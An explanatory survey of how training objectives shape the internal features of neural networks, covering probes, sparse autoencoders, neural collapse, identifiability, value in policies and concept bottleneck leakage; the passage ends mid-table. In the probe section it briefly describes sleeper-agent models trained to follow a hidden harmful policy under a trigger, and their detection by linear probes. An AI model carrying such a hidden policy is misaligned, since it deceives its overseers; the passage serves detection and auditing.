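# Reading the internal features of neural networks, and how far training objectives shape them

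## What it means to read a network's features, and for an objective to leak into them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical parameters. Training automatically adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs score well on a measure that engineers have chosen. Nobody writes the steps that the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work them out afterwards. Much of this work searches for internal features, which are properties of the input, such as the colour of an object or the language of a sentence, that the network represents as it computes its answer. Auditors read features because output tests can miss problems, as a model may behave well under test and badly later. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), names hidden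 deception as a case that calls for examining a model's internals.

However, the features came from training the network on an objective. A feature that an auditor has labelled "triangle" may track triangles, but it may also track whatever training rewarded, if the two usually appeared together. How often this happens and what prevents it are empirical questions, and the experiments on them share a vocabulary.

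### One small network and its parts

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran a simple experiment on pictures that introduces most of the terms. Each picture shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, slightly rotated and placed at random. They trained separate networks to name the shape, the texture or the colour, using two standard image-recognition designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

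The AlexNet version of the shape network takes in a picture as a grid of 224 by 224 coloured pixels and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. Two of the late layers have only 29 units each. The 29 numbers that such a layer produces for a picture are the network's *representation* of the picture at that layer. A *feature* is a property of the picture that the representation encodes, such as redness, usually along a direction (a particular weighted sum of the 29 numbers) and sometimes in a single unit. The *training objective* is the quantity that training lowers or raises. Here it is a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct shape. For an agent that learns by trial and error, it is a reward to maximise. The layers up to the 29 numbers act as an *encoder*, turning pixels into a representation that later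 layers use to pick a shape name. Training was *end-to-end*, meaning that it adjusted all of these layers together to reduce the one penalty.

A person can't tell whether 29 numbers represent something red just by looking at them. Hermann and Lampinen therefore froze each network, recorded its representations, and trained a second, much smaller model, called a *probe*, to predict colour, shape or texture from them. Their probe was linear. It computes Wh + b, where h is the representation, and converts the results into probabilities. It learns W and b from labelled pictures. If a probe predicts the colour of new pictures well above chance (one in seven in this experiment), colour is *decodable* from that layer.

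Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the picture patch by patch) before any training. Shape was less decodable, and texture least. Training on a property made it more decodable, unless it was already perfectly decodable. Properties that the task didn't need became less decodable than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. So if a probe finds colour in a network trained to classify shape, it is detecting information that was already in the input and that training only partly removed. Without the untrained network for comparison, a reader could easily attribute that information to the training objective.

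*Mutual information*, written I(X;Y), measures this as the number of bits that knowing Y gives about X. If a picture has one of eight equally likely colours, a representation that identifies the colour carries 3 bits about it, and one that only separates four warm colours from four cold ones carries 1 bit. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property. The estimate depends on the probe, and researchers disagree about which kind to use. Some want the most powerful probe available, since it should come closest to the full amount of information. Others prefer a simple one, because a powerful probe can memorise its training examples. Belinkov reviews a check by Hewitt and Liang that trains the probe again on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.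 The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for non-linear ones.

### How an objective can show in features

*Objective leakage*, in a broad sense, is information about the training objective, or structure that the objective imposed, in features that should describe only the input. (Work on concept bottleneck models, networks that must predict human-named concepts first and their final label from those concepts, has a narrower formal definition.)

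An objective affects which information a representation keeps. The shape network's partial loss of texture is one example. Hermann and Lampinen found a stranger one when they trained an AlexNet on pictures in which shape and colour always went together, so either could predict the label. The network kept colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of its layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training, although shape predicted every label. In a separate test without pictures, they gave a small network two clues to a yes-or-no label. One clue needed only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the other needed a harder computation (exclusive-or) and was right 90 per cent of the time. The network relied more on the easy clue even when that clue was right only 80 per cent of the time.

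What a representation keeps thus depends on both the objective and what the architecture extracts easily. An auditor cannot tell whether a property was useful just from whether a probe finds it. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which models were trained on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not have helped with the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it.

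Two networks can also keep much the same information and arrange it differently. Hermann and Lampinen measured how far apart a layer's responses were for every pair of pictures in a set, then correlated these distances between networks. Two networks trained on shape correlated at 0.62 on average, and two trained on texture at 0.41. Networks trained on different tasks resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network, while two untrained networks correlated at 0.62. The task affected the correlations much more than the architecture or the choice of layer did. But the measure can miss a feature that a network has learned. A network trained to report both the easy and the hard clue looked very much like one trained on the easy clue alone. *Representation biases* (2025) treats this as a general limit, in that an analyst who doesn't know in advance what to look for may struggle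 to detect a feature that the representation is biased away from.

An objective can shape a network's features without the network containing anything like a record of its goal. The shape network, for example, does not need a unit for "name the shape". Other networks may contain a readable quantity that belongs to the objective itself. Suppose a network plays a game in which touching a red triangle earns a point. Estimating each position's *value*, the total future reward to expect from it, makes good play easier, and a probe might recover that estimate from the activations, much as it recovers colour. In language models, the nearest example in Barez and colleagues' survey is the sleeper agent, a model that researchers have trained to behave normally in one context (such as a prompt with the year 2023) and to follow a hidden harmful policy in another. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the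 hidden behaviour with simple linear probes, although the examples they used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe detects only whether the policy is active, which is good evidence of a planted objective but does not reveal the objective's content.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Using a probe requires naming the property first, so an auditor who does not know what a network has learned needs another method. Reading units one at a time mostly fails in language models, because a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in small networks that have to pass, for instance, five features through two dimensions.

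Five features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature at strength 1 then registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as a negative number on the other two directions. A later step can remove this interference by subtracting a small amount and setting everything below zero to zero, which leaves only the true feature. This fails when several features are present at once, so it is useful only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, adds that rare features are natural candidates for shared dimensions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that units with several meanings can arise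 even when there are enough units for all the features.

If superposition does hold, then each representation is a sum of a few directions out of a long list, and the task is to find the list. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) attempts this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small language models, and their version is easy to follow:

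1. Run the language model on text and record its representation x at one layer for each token, a word or piece of a word. In the smaller model, Pythia-70M, x has 512 numbers.
2. Encode. Multiply x by a matrix M, add an offset b, and set negative results to zero: c = ReLU(Mx + b). The list c is longer than x, twice as long in the SAEs whose features they scored for readability.
3. Decode. Each row of M is a direction fᵢ, and the rows together are the *dictionary*. Rebuild the representation as a weighted sum of them: x̂ = Σ cᵢfᵢ.
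4. Adjust M and b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁ as small as possible. The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction loss. The sum of the coefficients, ‖c‖₁, is the sparsity penalty, and α sets its weight.

The penalty drives most coefficients to zero, so only a few dictionary entries account for each representation. The rows of M have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the rows to match. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. The encoder in an SAE is unrelated to the encoder of a network, despite the shared name.

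The dictionary's entries come without labels, so Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 look at text on which an entry was active, write a description, and use it to predict where else the entry would be active. An entry's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In one layer, an entry for words with the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. On average, the entries scored well above single units in the early layers but little better in the last.

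An SAE has its own training objective, however, which can also affect the features. The sparsity penalty makes a feature look weaker than it is, because the penalty grows with activation. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the design of an SAE also determines which concepts it can find. In the design above, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. The design that keeps the k largest coefficients suits concepts that can be separated by angle and that all take up the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may not fit these assumptions. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise traces the standard method to the assumption that concepts are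 directions, under which a curved concept appears as a group of entries that jointly span it. SAE features can also be unreliable, as two SAEs that start from different random numbers often share fewer than half of their features. An odd pattern in SAE features can therefore come from the network's objective or from the SAE's, and the features alone are not enough to tell which.

### Information that is present and information that the network uses

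A probe is trained separately from the network it reads, so its accuracy shows that a property can be recovered from the representation, but not whether the network uses that property. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the internal states of language models contain much information that never reaches the output, sometimes including the correct answer to a question that the model answers with a fabrication.

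Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured the gap between what probes can recover from a network and what the network uses. Their network, a vision transformer, counts black squares and rectangles. It cuts the picture into patches, keeps a vector for each, and collects what it needs for the answer in one additional vector. They ran it on a picture with a square and a rectangle, and on the same picture without the rectangle, then copied the square's vector from the first run into the second. In the middle layers this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the square was identical in both pictures and probes recovered the count from such vectors only poorly. In the final layers probes recovered the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the vector changed nothing. Probes could recover the count from the vector that collects the answer from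 the middle layers on, but copying that vector had an effect only near the end. The pattern held over 20 pairs of pictures. The study covers one network on toy images, and with three or four objects the copying did not reliably restore the full count, but it shows that probes can miss information the network uses and can find information it does not use.

Copying activations in this way, called *activation patching*, is one of several interventions that test whether a network uses a property. Another is to remove the property. If a probe has learned a direction w for it, a researcher can replace h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which deletes everything along w, and check whether the network performs worse. A researcher can also *steer* the network by adding a multiple of the direction and checking whether its behaviour changes as the label predicts. When Cunningham and colleagues removed an SAE feature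 that responds to apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the probability the model gave to "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses that feature for possessives and contractions.

Interventions can also mislead. Behaviour may survive a removal because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, and an added direction may work through a route that the network does not normally use. Interventions are still much better evidence than probes that a network uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies them to a probe that separates truthful from deceptive behaviour in a fact-checking task, and finds that many of the SAE features the probe relied on were readouts that played little part in producing the behaviour. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and affect behaviour, whereas Hermann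 and Lampinen use it for any property of the input. The difference between decoding information and showing that the network uses it is particularly important for objectives, because recovering value from a game-playing network with a probe does not by itself show that the network uses value to choose its moves.

### What an auditor wants, and what "separately trained" can mean

Suppose the game-playing network's "triangle" feature responds strongly to red triangles and faintly to blue ones. Its response then reflects both whether a triangle is present and how much that triangle is worth. This leakage makes the feature less reliable for an auditor who wants to know what was on the screen when the network made a mistake. But an auditor who suspects that the network has learned to pursue the wrong goal can use the leakage as a clue, and would want it to be easy to see. Removing the leakage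 from the features does not remove the objective from the system, because the objective may still act in a later component that nobody has inspected.

The choice of tool also depends on the purpose. An auditor who can name the suspected objective can train a probe for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs have an advantage when nobody can name the concept beforehand, as in audits for unknown biases.

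Both auditors may hear that a system's features come from a "separately trained" extractor, a phrase with two meanings. It can mean *decoupled training*, in which engineers train an encoder before the component that uses it and do not use that component's errors to adjust the encoder. For example, they might take a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reuse it as the fixed front end of another vision system. (If they go on to adjust the front end for the new task, the training is no longer decoupled.) In decoupled training, the later objective does not directly shape the features, but the encoder had an objective of its own. Hermann and Lampinen warn that this earlier training may suppress features that the later task needs.

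The phrase can also refer to a *post hoc extractor*, such as an SAE trained on a finished network. Training the extractor separately keeps it from changing the network's features, but the network's own objective has already shaped them. An SAE trained on the end-to-end shape network, for example, would start from representations in which texture had already faded.

The two claims need different experiments. Researchers can learn whether decoupled training keeps a reward out of an encoder only by training comparable encoders with and without influence from the component that uses them, then comparing the features. To test whether a post hoc extractor recovers features faithfully, they need a network whose features they already know.

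## What theory and synthetic tests say an objective does to features

Some facts about a representation follow from the objective alone. A network that names colours without error must carry information about colour through every layer on the way to its answer, whatever its architecture. It is much harder to tell whether the network also carries information about shape. Theory answers part of this question, and researchers have studied the rest using small networks and data whose properties they control.

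### The least that a representation can keep

A simple example has eight equally likely pictures, one for each combination of two colours, two shapes and two positions. Identifying a picture takes 3 bits, one per property. A network turns a picture X into a representation Z, and the label Y is the picture's colour, which carries 1 bit of information.

*Information Dropout* (2016) defines Z as *sufficient* for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), which means Z keeps all the information the picture has about the label. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if I(X;Z) is as small as possible. With only eight pictures, a representation amounts to sorting them into groups and giving each group one vector. The minimal sufficient representation is then the coarsest sorting that still separates the labels, as *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) describes for the general case.

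| What Z keeps | Groups of pictures | I(X;Z) | Sufficient for colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2 groups of 4 | 1 bit | Yes, and minimal |
| Colour and position | 4 groups of 2 | 2 bits | Yes |
| Colour, shape and position | 8 single pictures | 3 bits | Yes |
| Shape and position | 4 groups of 2 | 2 bits | No |

A colour classifier can get a perfect score with any of the sufficient representations, whether or not they keep position, because its penalty depends only on the colour it outputs. A perfect autoencoder has to rebuild the whole picture from Z, so its representation must separate all eight pictures and therefore carries 3 bits.

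The classifier could also keep information that nobody would think to look for. Suppose Z records colour, plus a single bit that is 1 for squares on the left and triangles on the right, and 0 otherwise. This representation is sufficient and carries 2 bits, but a probe for either shape or position would do no better than chance.

Ordinary training includes no explicit pressure towards a minimal representation. The *information bottleneck* method adds it by minimising H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z), where H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the label given Z, and β is the weight on each bit Z keeps about the picture. *Information Dropout* points out that the first term is the average cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If β is tiny but positive, the one-bit representation gives the lowest total, since it predicts colour as well as the others while keeping fewer bits. If β is zero, as in ordinary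 training, all the sufficient representations give the same total.

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) proposed approximate minimal sufficient representations as the ideal for deep networks. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that exact ones exist only for very special families of distributions. They also argued that ordinary training compresses away irrelevant information even though its objective does not explicitly require this. Saxe and colleagues disputed this argument in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), finding that the compression depended on the kind of unit in the network and was absent with the common ReLU.

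Part of the trouble is that I(X;Z) doesn't depend on how close together the vectors are. If the eight pictures land on eight different vectors, it is 3 bits. A network without noise loses information in this strict sense only when two pictures land on exactly the same vector. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) therefore measures only the information that a trained decoder can extract. The networks in that study gained usable information about an irrelevant component early in training and lost it later, ending at a minimal sufficient solution. So some networks do compress without an explicit penalty, but if training stops early, they may still hold information that a longer run would have removed.

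### Neural collapse

In one setting, classifiers come visibly close to the minimum. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers of three standard designs on seven data sets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training images. They then examined the last-layer features, the vector that each network passes to its final linear classifier.

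As training went on, the vectors for pictures of the same class moved closer to their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with those angles as large as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages tends to −1/(C−1), so two averages point in opposite directions, three sit 120 degrees apart, and ten sit about 96 degrees apart. The final classifier's weights for each class lined up with that class's average, so choosing a label became equivalent to picking the nearest class average. Papyan and colleagues called this pattern *neural collapse*.

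In the eight-picture example, full collapse would put all four red pictures on one point and the four blue ones on the opposite point, so that layer would no longer encode shape or position. The collapsed features of a C-class classifier also occupy only C−1 dimensions, as *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) explains, so a ten-class network with 512 units in its last layer would use only nine dimensions there.

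Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, and generally more in deeper ones. They measured every hidden layer of interest in three network designs on five data sets. The spread within each class shrank mostly in the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the angles between classes kept widening with depth. On CIFAR100, a harder data set with 100 classes, however, training did not significantly reduce the spread within classes. All these measurements used training pictures, so they don't show how tightly new pictures cluster. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that even the deepest features usually stop short of exact collapse.

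Theory gives some reason to expect the pattern in modern architectures. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that when training penalises large weights, the best possible parameter settings of very deep networks are approximately collapsed, and get closer to full collapse as depth increases. Their proof assumes that all classes are the same size and that identical inputs always have the same label. Ordinary text breaks the second assumption, because the same opening words can continue in several ways. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches the optimum.

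Training often doesn't reach neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network for 600 epochs (passes through the training data) with cross-entropy alone. The network had perfect training accuracy from the tenth epoch, but its ratio of within-class to between-class variation never fell below 0.076, far above the 0.01 threshold for collapse. Switching to a squared-error loss partway through produced collapse, unless the penalty on large weights was too strong. Class structure can also appear well before collapse. In *The Sign Code* (2026), most of the networks trained for 80 epochs on photographs of house numbers still had a ratio above 1, but in the wide and deep ones the pattern of positive and negative activations already separated the classes.

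An auditor should therefore expect the last layer of a long-trained classifier to be the worst place to look for information other than the label. How bad it is depends on the loss, the weight penalty and the length of training, and an auditor can't determine any of these from the finished features.

### Why the same information can take many forms

An objective can determine how much information a representation contains without determining how that information is arranged. Many auditors would like *disentangled* features, where each coordinate of the representation follows one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position or brightness. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

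Their theorem starts from two or more independent factors, z, that generate the data. For any such z there are infinitely many one-to-one functions that mix the factors thoroughly, so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, and yet leave the distribution of z exactly as it was. The simplest case is a rotation. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is a round hill that looks the same from every side. Now define

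u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

This turns the axes by 45 degrees, and because the hill is round, u₁ and u₂ are again independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose one process draws pictures from z, and another starts from u, turns it back into z and then draws in the same way. Both produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learner that sees only the pictures cannot tell which pair of factors is the real one. The proof extends to factors that are not normal by stretching each one until it is normal, rotating, and then undoing the stretching.

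Both versions contain the same information, and a linear probe can recover z₁ equally well from either. The difference matters to someone who reads one unit at a time, because every unit of u responds to both factors.

Under the theorem, a particular architecture and data set could still favour the right axes. Locatello and colleagues checked this by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

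Some results are more positive because they give the learner more than unlabelled pictures and assume more about the data, so the theorem does not apply. In contrastive training, an encoder learns to give similar representations to two related views of the same thing and different ones to unrelated views. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that the best possible encoder recovers the true factors up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, that related views differ by a particular bell-shaped distribution around each point, that no two settings of the factors give the same picture, and that the encoder's outputs lie on a sphere of the same dimension. A linear probe would recover the factors from such an encoder, but individual units could still mix several factors because the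 result leaves the rotation undetermined.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied supervised models that score each label by taking the dot product of its vector with the input's representation. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every label for every input, and the labels are varied enough, their representations differ only by a linear transformation. This result does not show that either representation matches the factors that generated the data. Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that a classifier can recover those factors up to a linear transformation, assuming that the factors of each class scatter around a centre on a sphere and that the centres point in enough different directions.

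Classification can recover every factor in one theorem and erase all but the label in another because the two theorems assume different data. In Reizinger and colleagues' setting, the classes overlap, so the right answer for each picture is a set of graded probabilities, which show where the picture lies between the centres. Neural collapse occurs when each training picture has one certain label and the network has learned all the labels. The colour classifier clearly fits the second case, since its two labels never overlap.

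These positive results all describe a perfect optimum with unlimited data, and nobody can confirm their assumptions for photographs or text. The results make it plausible that linear probes work well on networks with rich objectives. Whether networks with different objectives end up with similar representations is a separate debate that depends on measurements.

### From a good policy to value

For agents that act for reward there is an equation that seems to settle the matter. In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and a temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Let Q(s,a) be the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the value of the state itself, both with bonuses included. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, show that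 the optimal policy π, which gives the probability of each action, satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/α, where V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

Suppose α is 1 and an agent has two moves with Q of 3 and 1. Then V = log(e³ + e¹) ≈ 3.13, and the moves have probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2, the same as the difference in Q, so anyone who sees the probabilities can work out how much better the first move is. Most networks with a fixed list of actions compute the scores behind these probabilities as weighted sums of their last hidden layer, so a linear probe could also recover the difference from that layer. This is the argument for expecting value information in any good policy, even one that wasn't trained to estimate value.

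However, the policy does not determine V. Adding 100 to both Qs raises V by 100 and leaves the policy unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a family of changes to the reward that shift the value of every state by an arbitrary amount without affecting which policy is best. A policy therefore determines how the moves available in a state compare, but not the value of the state, which is what someone auditing a game-playing network would usually probe for. For example, a corridor might have eight equally likely cells and a reward at the right-hand end that is worth less the longer it takes to reach. A player can always step right without any information about which cell it is in, but needs 3 bits to know the cell's exact value.

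The equation also holds for untrained networks, although not for the reward their engineers chose. Any policy that gives every move a nonzero probability is optimal for the reward α log π(a|s), because with this reward V is 0 everywhere and Q equals the reward.

A match with the engineers' reward would be informative, but the equation guarantees one only at the optimum of this objective. Real training stops short of that optimum, and many agents train with a small entropy bonus or none. A network might also play well by a rule such as "turn towards red", in which case the difference in Q appears only at the output. The equation is a good reason to look for value in hidden layers, though it does not show that value is there. Researchers have looked by comparing what policies and value estimators each need to represent and by searching language models for value neurons.

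### What small networks keep in practice

Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with coloured shapes is close to a direct test of minimality, because one property was the label and the others were irrelevant to it. A minimal representation would have left out the irrelevant properties, but training only weakened them.

Much of what remained was there before training, because random layers transform a picture without removing all the information in it. Each picture in a second data set showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. For an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25 per cent.

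Hermann and Lampinen also tested properties that were useful but unnecessary. One property fixed the label, and a second agreed with it in 10 to 90 per cent of pictures. Training weakened the network's representation of the second property by about the same amount at almost every level of agreement, and strengthened it slightly only at 90 per cent. When both properties predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured whichever was easier to decode before training. This preference could not have been predicted from sufficiency, since either property alone is enough. Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing untrained networks to forecast, with little compute, which features training will favour.

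In their test with an easy and a hard clue, each clue was assigned its own 16 binary digits of the input. Probes could recover a single digit with around 80 per cent accuracy even when its clue was useless. The network could get the hard clue only by combining digits, and probes could decode that clue reliably only when the network was using it. More powerful probes did little better. What remained of an unused clue was therefore mostly its individual input digits. The evidence so far comes from one kind of small network, but if this holds more widely, finding a property that is hard to compute is better evidence that training required it than finding something like colour.

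In these experiments the features competed to predict a single label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed the competition in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training networks to report several independent features through separate outputs. In the basic version, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network had four hidden layers and learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs, so both were present, as sufficiency requires.

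The two features differed greatly in strength, which Lampinen and colleagues measured as the share of the variation in a layer's activity that a linear regression can predict from the feature's value. *Representation biases*, which reviews the experiment, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one for around 5 per cent. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

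Learning order explains part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to come from how many ways a network can compute each feature. It can compute an odd-or-even test through various intermediate steps, each leaving a different pattern of activity, while there is essentially one way to copy an input. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the hard feature, and also trained it first, the gap disappeared.

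Other incidental aspects of training had similar effects. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, features that the network had to output earlier generally accounted for more. The direction of the bias varied with the architecture and training method. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets trained on the same single-object pictures favoured shape, although they too learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature.

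These differences in strength do not reflect how much the network relies on a feature. Steering along either feature's direction flipped the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other, except when the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one. But methods that look for large variation will tend to miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions along which activity varied most, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which recovered only once they kept at least four directions. They expect sparse autoencoders to share this weakness because the reconstruction loss rewards capturing large variation first, but they did not test this.

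The bias also carries over to components trained on top of these networks. Lampinen and colleagues froze some of the networks and trained new classifiers on their representations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied more on the easy one. In decoupled training, a later component may therefore inherit the encoder's bias even though it sends the encoder no gradients.

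All of these networks were small and their data artificial, which made it possible to know the right answer. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues that found a compatible pattern in ResNets trained on ImageNet, which learned simpler features earlier and relied on them more in their decisions. Language models process words whose meaning depends heavily on context, and the toy tasks had little such dependence.

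### How far success at a task constrains the features

Even when a network makes mistakes, theory can give a minimum for the information it must carry about a label. If it gets a balanced yes-or-no label right 90 per cent of the time, its representation must carry at least 0.53 bits about that label (1 bit, minus the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that a 10 per cent error rate allows). This accuracy doesn't limit how much other information the representation holds, which could include the entire input image. How much it does hold depends on the network's architecture, the loss and how long training went on.

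The form of the required information is fixed only at the end of the network, where a linear output layer must be able to read the answer. Earlier layers can hold it in any form that later layers can convert. *Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, to illustrate how little patterns of activity can resemble the computation behind them. The point matters to an auditor even if trained networks are far less extreme. A network trained only to choose moves never has to output the value of a state, so theory does not guarantee that it represents value, or that it does so linearly. If a linear probe for value fails, the network may lack the quantity or may hold it in another form.

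## Concept bottleneck experiments and the leakage of the task label

To build a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose a list of concepts in advance and label every training example with them, and training ties one unit to each concept. Researchers can then compare how much information a unit carries about the task label with how much its concept carries. This comparison is hard to make in an ordinary network, because nobody has specified what each unit should represent.

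### The model and its three training regimes

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models for two tasks. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was to identify the species of a bird in a photograph from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

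The model has two parts. A *concept model* g takes a picture x and outputs one number per concept, ĉ = g(x). A *label predictor* f takes only those numbers and outputs the label, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Engineers can turn most networks into this form by resizing one layer to have a unit for each concept and adding a penalty for wrong concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

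- *Independent*: train g to predict the true concepts from pictures, and separately train f to predict the label from the true concepts. The parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's predictions.
- *Sequential*: train g in the same way, freeze it, and train f on g's predictions.
- *Joint*: train both parts at once to minimise, over the training examples i and the concepts j,

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

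Here L_Y is the penalty for a wrong label, L_C is the penalty for a wrong concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept penalty. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary end-to-end training on the label, and as λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training. Independent and sequential training never use the label predictor's errors to adjust g, so both are forms of decoupled training, like the separate training of encoders in some reinforcement learning systems.

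| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square, grades 0 to 3) | Birds misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee dataset. It lowered accuracy on the bird dataset by several percentage points, most of which joint training recovered. Koh and colleagues noted that joint training may change the concepts to improve label prediction. The concept error rates on the bird dataset showed no sign of this, at 3.1 per cent for the joint model and 3.4 per cent for the others.

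The concepts that g passes to f can be soft or hard. A *soft* concept is a score or probability, such as 0.9 for "stripes". A *hard* concept is the 0 or 1 obtained by thresholding that number. All of these bottleneck models used soft concepts at test time.

One attraction of the design is that a user can *intervene*. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that concept and let f recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this with true concept values, correcting two concepts cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten concepts, the independent model did best because its label predictor had been trained on true values. In a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. They also found that this model's concept units were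 less well aligned with the true concepts.

### Information beyond the concept

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage in these models, a distinction he credits to Parisini and colleagues (2025) and to Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's output for it, and Y the label. *Task leakage* occurs when

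I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

so that the output carries more information about the label than the concept itself does. *Inter-concept leakage* makes the same comparison with another concept in place of the label: I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

Suppose that half the animals in a data set have stripes, half have label A and half label B, and stripes say nothing about the label. A concept model could produce these outputs for "stripes":

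| Stripes | Label | Soft output | Output after a threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A | 0.95 | 1 |
| Present | B | 0.90 | 1 |
| Absent | B | 0.10 | 0 |
| Absent | A | 0.05 | 0 |

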